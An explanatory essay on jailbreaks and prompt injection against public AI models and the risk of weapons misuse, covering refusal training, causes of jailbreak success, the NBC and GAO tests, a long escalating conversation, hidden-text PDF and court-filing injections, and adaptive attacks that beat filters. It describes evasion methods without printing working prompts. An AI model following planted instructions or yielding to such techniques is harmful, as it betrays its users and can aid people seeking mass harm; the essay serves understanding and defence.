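# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the misuse of public AI models for weapons

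## Public AI models and the worry about weapons

A public AI model is a language model to which outsiders can send text through a chat page, an app or a programming interface. Most people know them through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The developers train these models to refuse some requests, including requests for help with weapons, and put further checks around them. Both the training and the checks are safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a user help the safeguards should have blocked. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page or a document, and a model that reads it follows them against the wishes of the person it is working for.

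The worry about weapons is that someone who wants to hurt many people might get past a public model's safeguards and, with its help, do what they could not have done with a search engine and a library. How likely this is depends partly on systems that most users never see.

### From question to answer

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to produce new text. Its developer starts with a neural network, which is a set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called "weights". In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs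 hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The resulting knowledge is spread across the weights, so a developer who wants to remove part of it can't just find an entry and delete it.

The model is only one component of what the public uses. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat page, web access and content checks.

Suppose a furniture shop runs its help desk on a model that it rents from a developer, and a customer asks about a late delivery. The shop's software starts the model's input with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as to be polite and talk only about furniture. The customer normally doesn't see this prompt. The software then adds the customer's message, the earlier conversation and perhaps a document it has fetched, such as the delivery record. A filter may check the input before the model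 receives it all as one continuous text. The model writes its answer piece by piece. In many recent systems, it produces intermediate reasoning first. A second filter may check the answer before the customer gets it.

These filters are usually classifiers, separate models that judge whether a text is dangerous. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) laid out a full set of safeguards for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In their design, the first classifier immediately rejects and logs a harmful request, and the second reads the request and answer together.

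So the text in front of the model can come from the shop, the customer and whoever wrote the fetched document, and the model has little else to go on. That text can reveal little about misuse, as a case unrelated to weapons shows. In April 2026 Anthropic found an app studio running more than 4,700 invented dating profiles on Claude. Over two weeks, the profiles chatted with at least 25,000 people who thought they were talking to humans. The studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

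### What the provider can see

On a chat page, the provider runs the whole service, so it can see the conversation and the account behind it. With an API (application programming interface), the customer's own software sends text to the model and gets text back. The provider can see that text and which account pays for it, but not necessarily who is using the software. In one of its 2026 cases, Anthropic found that a single account belonged to a reseller that was passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

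How long the provider can look back also varies. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can choose zero data retention on the API, in which case OpenAI does not keep most of that record. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but a platform that Anthropic investigated in May 2026 used a zero-retention service to serve virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude and to hide their questions.

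An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks of many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer. The provider sees what goes into and out of the model at each step, which can reveal more than a chat does because the agent handles the user's actual files. Anthropic could tell that a Russian group developing attack drones was testing on real hardware, since its sessions included loading software onto circuit boards. But the provider does not see work that the user does elsewhere. A weapons cell in northern Yemen split its project across many sessions so that no single one showed the purpose, and built simulation tools that run offline without Claude. Anthropic conceded that it had only a limited view of the overall programme.

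With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine, the developer sees nothing at all.

### How a model learns to refuse

After pre-training alone, a model continues whatever text it gets and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse during post-training, a second round of training that shapes its behaviour. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model example exchanges, such as a dangerous request followed by a refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards the model's good answers and penalises bad ones, often using scores based on human raters' preferences. Some developers first write down the principles they want the model to follow. The imaginary developer described by Clymer and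 colleagues trains its assistant to follow a "constitution", a document that prohibits answers which might help with large-scale harm.

This training produces a learned habit, which a request in an unfamiliar form may fail to trigger. It does not erase what the model knows. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants drafted plans with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The company uses such versions, only with trusted people, to measure the most the model can do.

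Developers often quote refusal rates. Meta claims that Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, refuses 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret without the list of requests tested, and the remaining 2% matters a good deal if a user can keep asking.

A simple rule of refusing every question that mentions a virus would make a model useless to many doctors and biologists. Blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it harms the developer's business as well as scientific work. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

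### Why the knowledge is there at all

AI models learn virology and genetic engineering from the scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions of biology in their training text, though no developer sets out to teach them about weapons. Their knowledge of these subjects has grown quickly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed a test of how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments, with human specialists answering questions in their own fields for comparison. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from scoring below the specialists to scoring comfortably above them. The test does not measure whether a model's answers would help someone working in a laboratory.

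A developer can filter some dangerous material out of the training data, but much of biology is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Several nations pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraine and muscle spasms. The information that helps a person work on a dangerous pathogen may also be used to make a vaccine. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra describes the hope that AI will speed up the search for cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and she argues for safeguards with that hope in mind.

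Governments are sensibly trying both to benefit from AI in biology and to prevent its misuse. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times, the lab is meant to use AI to speed up medical research and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

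### Which weapons, and why biology comes first

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons poison people; biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or toxins that living things produce; radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. All other weapons are conventional, a category in which Anthropic includes firearms, missiles, armed drones, bombs and other munitions, and the systems that aim and control them. Anthropic added developing software for conventional weapons to its published categories of misuse only in September 2026.

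Developers have worried about biology for longer. Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that leading AI companies had published by July 2025 and found that every one covered biological risk. It gives two reasons for its own concern. The first is that a virus used in an attack could spread far beyond the people it first infects, unlike a bomb. The second is that practical obstacles that used to protect people by chance have weakened. The price of made-to-order genetic material has fallen, and standard kits and equipment are easy to get, so lack of know-how is now a larger share of the remaining barrier. Nuclear weapons are different because they need fissile material, which is very hard to make, which states guard closely, and which a chatbot cannot supply.

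OpenAI has warned that its models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry safety report that found that several leading developers had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. The developers took these measures as a precaution and had not shown that the models would give such help. Anthropic describes the risk as low probability and high impact, and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about its size.

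### Who is asking

The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons in the period after the summer of 2025. That number doesn't show how many of them intended harm, because a crime novelist, a worried parent, a curious teenager and a poisoner may all start with the same question.

Most safeguards are aimed at the lone attacker with little training. Clymer and colleagues define this attacker as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a misuse attempt as serious only when such a person puts more than two weeks into it.

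Organised groups bring their own skills and equipment. The Yemeni cell already had weapons hardware and used Claude in place of software engineers. The Russian drone builders seem to have been freelancers who also took civilian work. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to them, eight were used only for ordinary civilian work.

State programmes are harder to recognise, because the people in them are usually working scientists. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The users may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic concludes that a user who openly declares a wish to do harm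 is probably not sophisticated.

Specialists disagree about which of these people should worry us most. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London argues that AI amplifies trained researchers' existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing The Guardian, reports that experts see organisations with laboratories as the more immediate danger. Yet Anthropic built its biological classifier mainly to keep known weapons out of novices' reach.

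Finally, authorised testers try to defeat safeguards to find their faults. This is called red teaming, and much of what the public knows about jailbreaks comes from people who do it professionally.

### The argument in four premises

The case for concern about public access runs as follows.

1. People can defeat the safeguards on public models, or avoid them.
2. A model that somebody uses in this way keeps its ability.
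3. Its help makes a real difference to a person who is trying to make a weapon.
4. People with such aims do try.

Therefore public access to these models raises the risk of weapons, unless the defences hold.

The word "avoid" in the first premise is broad enough to include going to a more permissive model after a refusal. The virologists' platform did this automatically, sending refused questions to a competitor's model. The second premise can be false even when the first is true. A researcher who planned bird-flu experiments with Claude got round Anthropic's regional block, but classifiers on the stronger models kept the researcher on the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. Clymer and colleagues measure this loss of usefulness directly. Their imaginary developer gives each answer that a red team extracts a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful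 as the model would have given without safeguards.

The third premise concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means they have. People often confuse it with the first premise, but a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, provides good evidence for the first and very little for the third. In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with planning attacks. All four put up some resistance but gave usable information in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*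 (2026), but asked whether the testing showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

Large totals of banned accounts are of little use in assessing the fourth premise. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but that total covers breaches of all its rules and does not measure how many of the users wanted a weapon.

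Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways a developer can argue that a model is safe to release. The first is to show that the model lacks the ability to help someone cause harm, in which case it hardly matters whether anyone breaks the safeguards. If the model does have that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will stop people from using it. For this second kind of argument, Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk in a world without the AI assistant, then the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place. They count only the difference against the assistant.

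All four premises also have to hold for the same person, or for people working together. The GAO's investigators could get round the safeguards, but they did not intend to attack anyone. A state virologist has a laboratory and years of training, so may have less use for a chatbot's basic advice. A beginner would gain most from that advice, if it is any good, but may be least able to get it from the model or act on it.

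## Jailbreaks and why refusals can be defeated

Most of the evidence that people can defeat the safeguards on public models comes from jailbreaks, which are user inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a jailbreak as "a series of words that any user can send to a chatbot" and reports that researchers and keen users have publicly documented thousands of them.

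Researchers need a strict definition to count jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack as a changed version of a request that the developer has trained the model to refuse. The attack succeeds if the model answers the original request. In this setup, the attacker can't see the model's weights or alter its system prompt, but can adjust each attempt based on the last reply.

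Their scoring has only three outcomes: the model refuses, it gives an answer on the topic, or the result is unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, noting only that they often looked informative. A reported "successful" jailbreak may therefore mean only that the model answered.

### What doesn't count as a jailbreak

If a chatbot explains how to make a poison when somebody asks outright, nobody has defeated a safeguard, because the safeguard never worked. The Wall Street Journal's investigation, as The Decoder summarises it, found that some ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons got step-by-step guides. OpenAI employees said that even high-school biology students could follow them. If those users asked outright, the guides are a sign of poor refusal training, and we can't learn anything about jailbreaks from them. Such a failure would be worse than a jailbreak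 in one way, since the users needed no skill, but it is also easier to fix, because the developer can find it by asking the obvious questions.

An honest answer to a dual-use question isn't a jailbreak either. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, gave NBC News the example of a student writing a term paper on how viruses spread in a subway car. A terrorist might want to know the same thing. If both send the same words and get the same answer, the model has done what its developer intended, even though the terrorist will misuse the answer. Lying about one's purpose can be a jailbreak, but only if the lie gets an answer that the model would otherwise have refused to give.

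Opening an account under a false identity defeats a check on who may use the service, but the model still refuses the same requests. The bird-flu researcher who got round Anthropic's regional block still had requests refused.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, adjusting its weights until it no longer refuses. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that people can remove the built-in safeguards of such models permanently, and more easily than those of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The owner can then ask for anything in plain words. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the usual refusals remain for other users, and for the same user in a new conversation unless they send the jailbreak again.

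### The 54-page conversation

These distinctions don't neatly cover cases where someone gets dangerous advice just by talking to a model for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) describes tests that Klempner's employer, the AI safety company Alice, ran on several leading models in February 2026. The testers played a lone attacker. In one session, which ran to 54 pages, each request seemed reasonable next to the answer before it. No filter or refusal stopped the conversation, and by the end the model had given detailed help with highly dangerous biological materials.

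Klempner writes that the testers used no technical jailbreaks, only conversation and persuasion, but later in the same article he describes the pattern as a kind of jailbreaking.

On the definition above, the 54-page session was a jailbreak if the developer meant the model to refuse that kind of help, and if the model would have refused the final request without the conversation before it. The first condition seems safe to assume, because Alice counted an answer as a failure only when its chemists and biologists judged it both highly unsafe and usable in practice. Klempner doesn't report how the model responded to the final request on its own, so some of what happened in the session may have been plain failure to refuse. He does report such a comparison for a different test, in which a jailbreak took no technical skill. The model rejected a request about an explosive device, then answered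 the same request after the tester added a single word.

A curious person might have a similar conversation without planning it. "Jailbreak" is a slightly loose term for that, but the developer has the same flaw to fix.

The case also exposes a weakness in how developers test, because a test that sends one request and checks one reply will miss a failure that builds up over dozens of exchanges. Klempner adds that a model's refusal to help with one stage of a project doesn't matter if it helps with all the others. He wants safeguards to assess the whole conversation and whether a legitimate user would have any reason to hold it. Some developers, including Anthropic, can close a chat that reaches a dangerous topic, but other services let the user continue after a refusal and try a different approach.

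Klempner's examples are good evidence that a long conversation can end in such a failure, but they don't show how often this happens. He gives no failure rates, and a company whose business is AI safety has some interest in finding problems.

### Two proposed causes

The best-known explanation for why a model refuses a request in one form but answers it in another comes from Wei and colleagues. They studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since replaced, and proposed two causes.

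The first reason refusals can be defeated is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. They agree for nearly all requests. A helpful answer to a question about cooking, for example, is also a safe one. But an attacker can write an input for which refusing conflicts with the first two goals. The model has learned to follow instructions that look harmless, since training penalised it for refusing them. It has also learned from ordinary text that a passage rarely reverses the direction it starts in. If these tendencies outweigh the tendency to refuse, the model answers. Developers don't normally write a rule for which goal takes priority. The model learns the balance from training examples, and an unusual input can upset it.

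To test whether the conflict made an attack succeed, Wei and colleagues changed only the part that was meant to create it. GPT-4 then stopped giving the forbidden answers. In one of these tests it gave none for any request in the set, which suggests that the attack had worked because of the conflict and that odd wording alone was not enough.

The second cause is that safety training uses far fewer examples, and covers fewer kinds of input, than pre-training, from which a model picks up skills that nobody planned. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that never came up when it was learning to refuse, and answer without caution. Researchers call it mismatched generalisation when a model's ability carries over to a new form of request but its refusals don't.

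The known families of attack include role-play, disguised purposes, encoded text, gradual escalation and automated search, and some attacks combine several of these.

Wei and colleagues tested their two ideas by building new attacks from them. They tried the attacks on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, and on another 317 that GPT-4 had generated and that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the red teaming, which earlier safety work had tried to address. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. Both results can be true, because a model can get much better at refusing direct requests and still be easy to trick.

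This result supports the theory but doesn't prove that it explains every jailbreak. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for mismatched generalisation. Its experiments combined attacks that a model could resist one at a time. The reasoning was that a combination takes the input further from anything in the safety training.

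If the explanation is right, making models larger won't solve the problem. The competition between goals would remain, because it comes from what the developer trains the model to do. The gap in coverage might grow, since a larger model learns more skills that safety training would have to cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple filter does little against a message that the model can interpret but the filter can't.

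Developers have since put much stronger classifiers around their models, so an attacker may now have to get past these as well as the model's own training. But according to a GAO briefing on the malicious use of generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. One reason it gives is that these systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one.

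### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks work for only one question, or one wording of it, while a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. The difference matters here because anyone trying to build a weapon would need a series of answers.

Suppose a project needs eight answers, and each independently has a 0.5 probability of getting past the safeguards. The probability of getting all eight is 0.5⁸, which is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. On these assumptions, a jailbreak that works half the time nearly always leaves the attacker missing at least one answer.

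A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the eight results are no longer independent. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding one input that gets the model to answer all eight questions. That is 128 times the chance of getting the full set when the results were independent, even though the success rate on each question is still 50%. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to danger unless one also knows whether the successes occur together.

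The attacker can also repeat each question. Two independent tries per question raise the chance of getting all eight answers from 0.4% to 10%, and five tries raise it to 78%.

Repeated attempts can defeat much stronger safeguards too. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the probability that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%, and it rises to about 95% after 3,000 attempts. A developer's advertised refusal rate of 99.9% is not very informative unless something limits how often a person can try.

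Real attempts are not independent, and treating them as if they were can cause errors in either direction. If a model has learned to resist a certain approach, a thousand variations on it may all fail. But people learn from their failures, so later attempts may be better than early ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that tracks how models behave under attack, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

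Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. A thousand blocked questions about weapons from one account ought to attract attention. The calculation assumes that nobody is monitoring the account. IBTimes UK reports that in GAO's covert test, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat history, and the auditors couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors.

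An attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to search again for the next question, while someone who finds a universal one can keep using it, sell it or post it online. A beginner who wants a weapon could then use it without understanding why it works or knowing the person who found it. But a jailbreak that circulates widely will probably also reach the developer, and the large companies routinely update their models against the ones they learn of.

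### The NBC News test and what came after

In October 2025 NBC News reported that it had used one simple jailbreak prompt with many forbidden questions, including some about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its reporters obtained hundreds of answers from four OpenAI models, then tried the same prompt on other models.

| Model | How people could use it at the time | Result with the jailbreak |
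|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | An older model still available in ChatGPT | Answered 93% of the time |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT's fallback once a user reached a usage limit | Answered 49% of the time |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free to download | Answered 243 of 250 times (97.2%) |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | Refused in all 20 tests |
| Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok | Rival companies' latest major versions | Refused questions on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons |

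The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini matters because ChatGPT moved free users to the smaller model after ten messages in five hours, and paying users after 160 messages in three hours. The safeguards a user faced could therefore depend on how much they had recently used the service. For an attacker, the safeguards on a service's best model matter less than those on the least protected model that is still capable enough to help.

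GPT-5 refused all 20 attempts, but a jailbreak that works one time in twenty would still have a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The reporters also used a prompt that they already knew worked on other OpenAI models. The refusals by Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok show that this jailbreak didn't carry over to them, but not how they would have responded to one designed for them.

OpenAI said that o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release. NBC sent OpenAI its findings after the company asked for vulnerability reports that August. OpenAI still appeared not to have fixed the fault in several of the models when NBC published its story, so NBC withheld the wording of the prompt.

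Batalis reviewed ten of oss-120b's responses about biological weapons and found many individual steps that appeared correct. But the steps seemed to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

Within months, GAO's investigators had got past the safeguards of three of the rivals that had refused NBC. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions they tested as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. The investigators used common techniques for bypassing safeguards, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's own account of the test. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh called the results evidence that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

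The two tests should not be read as a trend because their methods differed. NBC repeated a fixed prompt and counted the results, whereas GAO's investigators could work on one chatbot for hours and change their approach. GAO also tried only one scenario on each platform, either a bomb or an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk reports that GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance. None of GAO's scenarios involved biology, so its test does not show how well developers' specialized biology filters work.

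The companies say their safeguards have improved since. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses in GAO's test on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported more refusals and safer alternatives in general, though IBTimes UK notes that nobody had independently verified this. Even if the result is right, replaying old requests is an easier test than facing a person who reads each refusal and tries something else. It shows that the old requests work less well, but not how long someone would need to find new ones that work.

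A successful jailbreak might still make a model's answers worse than usual, if handling a complicated input takes up much of the model's capacity. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual score, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. This supports the second premise of the argument about public access, that a model keeps its ability when somebody gets round its safeguards, and the support is strongest for the most capable models. NBC's prompt worked far more often on GPT-5-mini than on GPT-5. If jailbreaks weaken OpenAI's small models as much as they weakened Haiku, the models that are easiest to jailbreak also lose the most ability.

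## Prompt injection and how it differs from a jailbreak

In a jailbreak, the user is seeking forbidden help, whereas in a prompt injection the instructions come from someone else and the user may be doing nothing wrong.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a person types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name (Willison, 2025, *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*). Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands separately from the data, so the database never runs what is in the field.

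Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C points out that a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

Chat systems label the parts of the input by source, but models don't reliably use the labels. Willison describes research which found that a model identifies the source of a text partly by its style. The researchers reworded attack texts to look less like the format the model associated with a trusted source, without changing the meaning for a human reader. The attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

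### The sixth question

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a harmless case. He made an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, and saved it as a PDF. A PDF can contain text that software can extract but that doesn't show on the page. In a second version, Howard used such text to add a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and instructions to AI systems, such as one to state which model was answering. The two versions looked the same on screen.

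Howard then gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. An assistant has to convert the file into a form its model can process. For the second version, this put the hidden problem into the model's input along with the visible ones and Howard's request. Both assistants solved the hidden problem correctly, and neither produced a sixth answer for the version without hidden text.

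Claude noted on its answer sheet that the extra problem wasn't on the printed page, and Codex wrote on its own sheet that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. Neither assistant visibly obeyed those notes, which looked like an attempt to control them, but both were fooled by the text that looked like homework.

Howard ran each test only once, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. The only harm was some unnecessary algebra. The harm would be more serious if the assistant could spend money or send emails and the hidden text asked for a payment that looked like part of the job.

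### Who attacks, and whose rules they break

The Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) distinguishes the two attacks by who carries them out, the user in a jailbreak and a third party in a prompt injection.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also usually have different victims. A jailbreak breaks the developer's rules, and if it leads to a weapon, the people harmed are outside the conversation. An injection goes against the wishes of the user or the company that set up the assistant, and they lose the data or money. The planted instruction may ask only for something the developer allows, such as forwarding an email, so a model that refused every question about weapons could still follow it.

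Willison (2024) distinguishes the two differently. In the wording that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection requires an application that joins its developer's trusted text to untrusted text from someone else. In one of his examples, a user enters a request for a pirate poem into a translation app and gets the poem instead of a translation. Willison counts this as injection because the user's text overrode the developer's, but Kurakin and colleagues would not, because no third party is involved.

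Researchers call this "direct" prompt injection, and call it "indirect" when the instruction is in material that the model retrieves. Direct injection is so similar to jailbreaking that people often merge the two. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he thought of jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. According to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, the 2025 edition of OWASP's widely used list of security risks also groups them together. Direct injection could just as easily be called a form of jailbreak, since the user tricks the model in both.

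The pirate poem isn't a jailbreak in the sense used so far, because no safeguard was meant to block it. But if, to get help with a weapon, a user overrides an app's instructions, the input is both a direct injection and a jailbreak.

### What this has to do with weapons

One possible link is the filters around a model. Some filters are themselves language models, so an attacker could write text to mislead them.

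People have already tried prompt injection in court. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a man in Connecticut who represented himself and hid white text in his filings that asked any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court, which said it didn't use AI to review filings, took away his right to file electronically. In Brazil, lawyers included an instruction for the court's AI system in a petition, and the system flagged and blocked it.

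If someone did this to a weapons filter, the attacker would probably be the user and the result would be forbidden help, so the attack would be a jailbreak by another method. It further supports the first premise of the argument about public access, that people can defeat the safeguards, but not the claim that the help is worth having.

The other link is agents that can act in the physical world. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) presents an agent built into software that runs automated laboratories. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the agent writes the protocol for the instruments and robots. In tests on three simulated laboratories, it produced a working protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time. LIMSforum's *Securing the Autonomous Lab* discusses agents with permission to reorder reagents or adjust instruments. The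 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects that agents may soon coordinate several biological tools over a whole project, and that laboratories that customers can use remotely could lower the barriers further.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment or create a safety hazard. An attacker could use planted text to cause such a command deliberately.

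It is less clear that this would help anyone make a weapon, and sabotage seems a more likely use. A successful injection lets the attacker use someone else's permissions, but it doesn't provide any knowledge. The attacker would still have to know what to order or make, which a beginner doesn't, and then get hold of it. An expert may have easier ways to do both.

Armed forces are also connecting agents to their systems. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff have had agentic tools on the department's AI platform since December 2025. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that companies are already building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations.

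Current and former officers warn in Air Force Times' *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos* (2025) that adversaries will probably use prompt injection against such systems. Liav Caspi, formerly of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, compares it to "having a spy in your ranks". The officers' examples are stolen or deleted files, biased decisions and false information, and nobody in the article describes planted text causing a weapon to fire.

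Bad information could still have serious consequences. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article gives this as an example of what can go wrong when a system mixes intelligence with public data, and doesn't claim that anyone tampered with the data. An adversary could try to cause a similar mistake by planting text in the public data.

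No public report seems to describe an actual weapons case of either kind. The injections that security companies find in the wild are mostly about money, data and access:

- In July 2026 Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.
- By October Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.
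- Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 26% of the "agent skills" it flagged as suspicious, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do, contained prompt injection or a related attack.

These companies sell protection against such attacks, and an army that found planted text in its own systems might not disclose it. But on present evidence, the link between prompt injection and weapons is only a prediction. The danger also depends more on what people connect a public model to than on who can chat with it.

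### Training models and filtering text

One remedy for prompt injection is to train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and the model should treat anything in a fetched document as information, not as instructions. Developers also use filters to check documents for planted instructions before the model reads them.

Both can look much more effective in tests than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents that did jobs such as banking and travel booking. It started with the fixed set of attacks used in most earlier tests, then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted text, with feedback only on whether each version had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked all of the fixed attacks, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

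PIGuard did even worse in an earlier test by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks. According to Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, automated attacks got past PIGuard 71% of the time and past most of the others more than 90% of the time. People in an online contest with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund defeated every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the defence fully, whereas AutoDojo's attacker didn't know which defence it was facing, if any. That may explain much of the gap between PIGuard's two figures.

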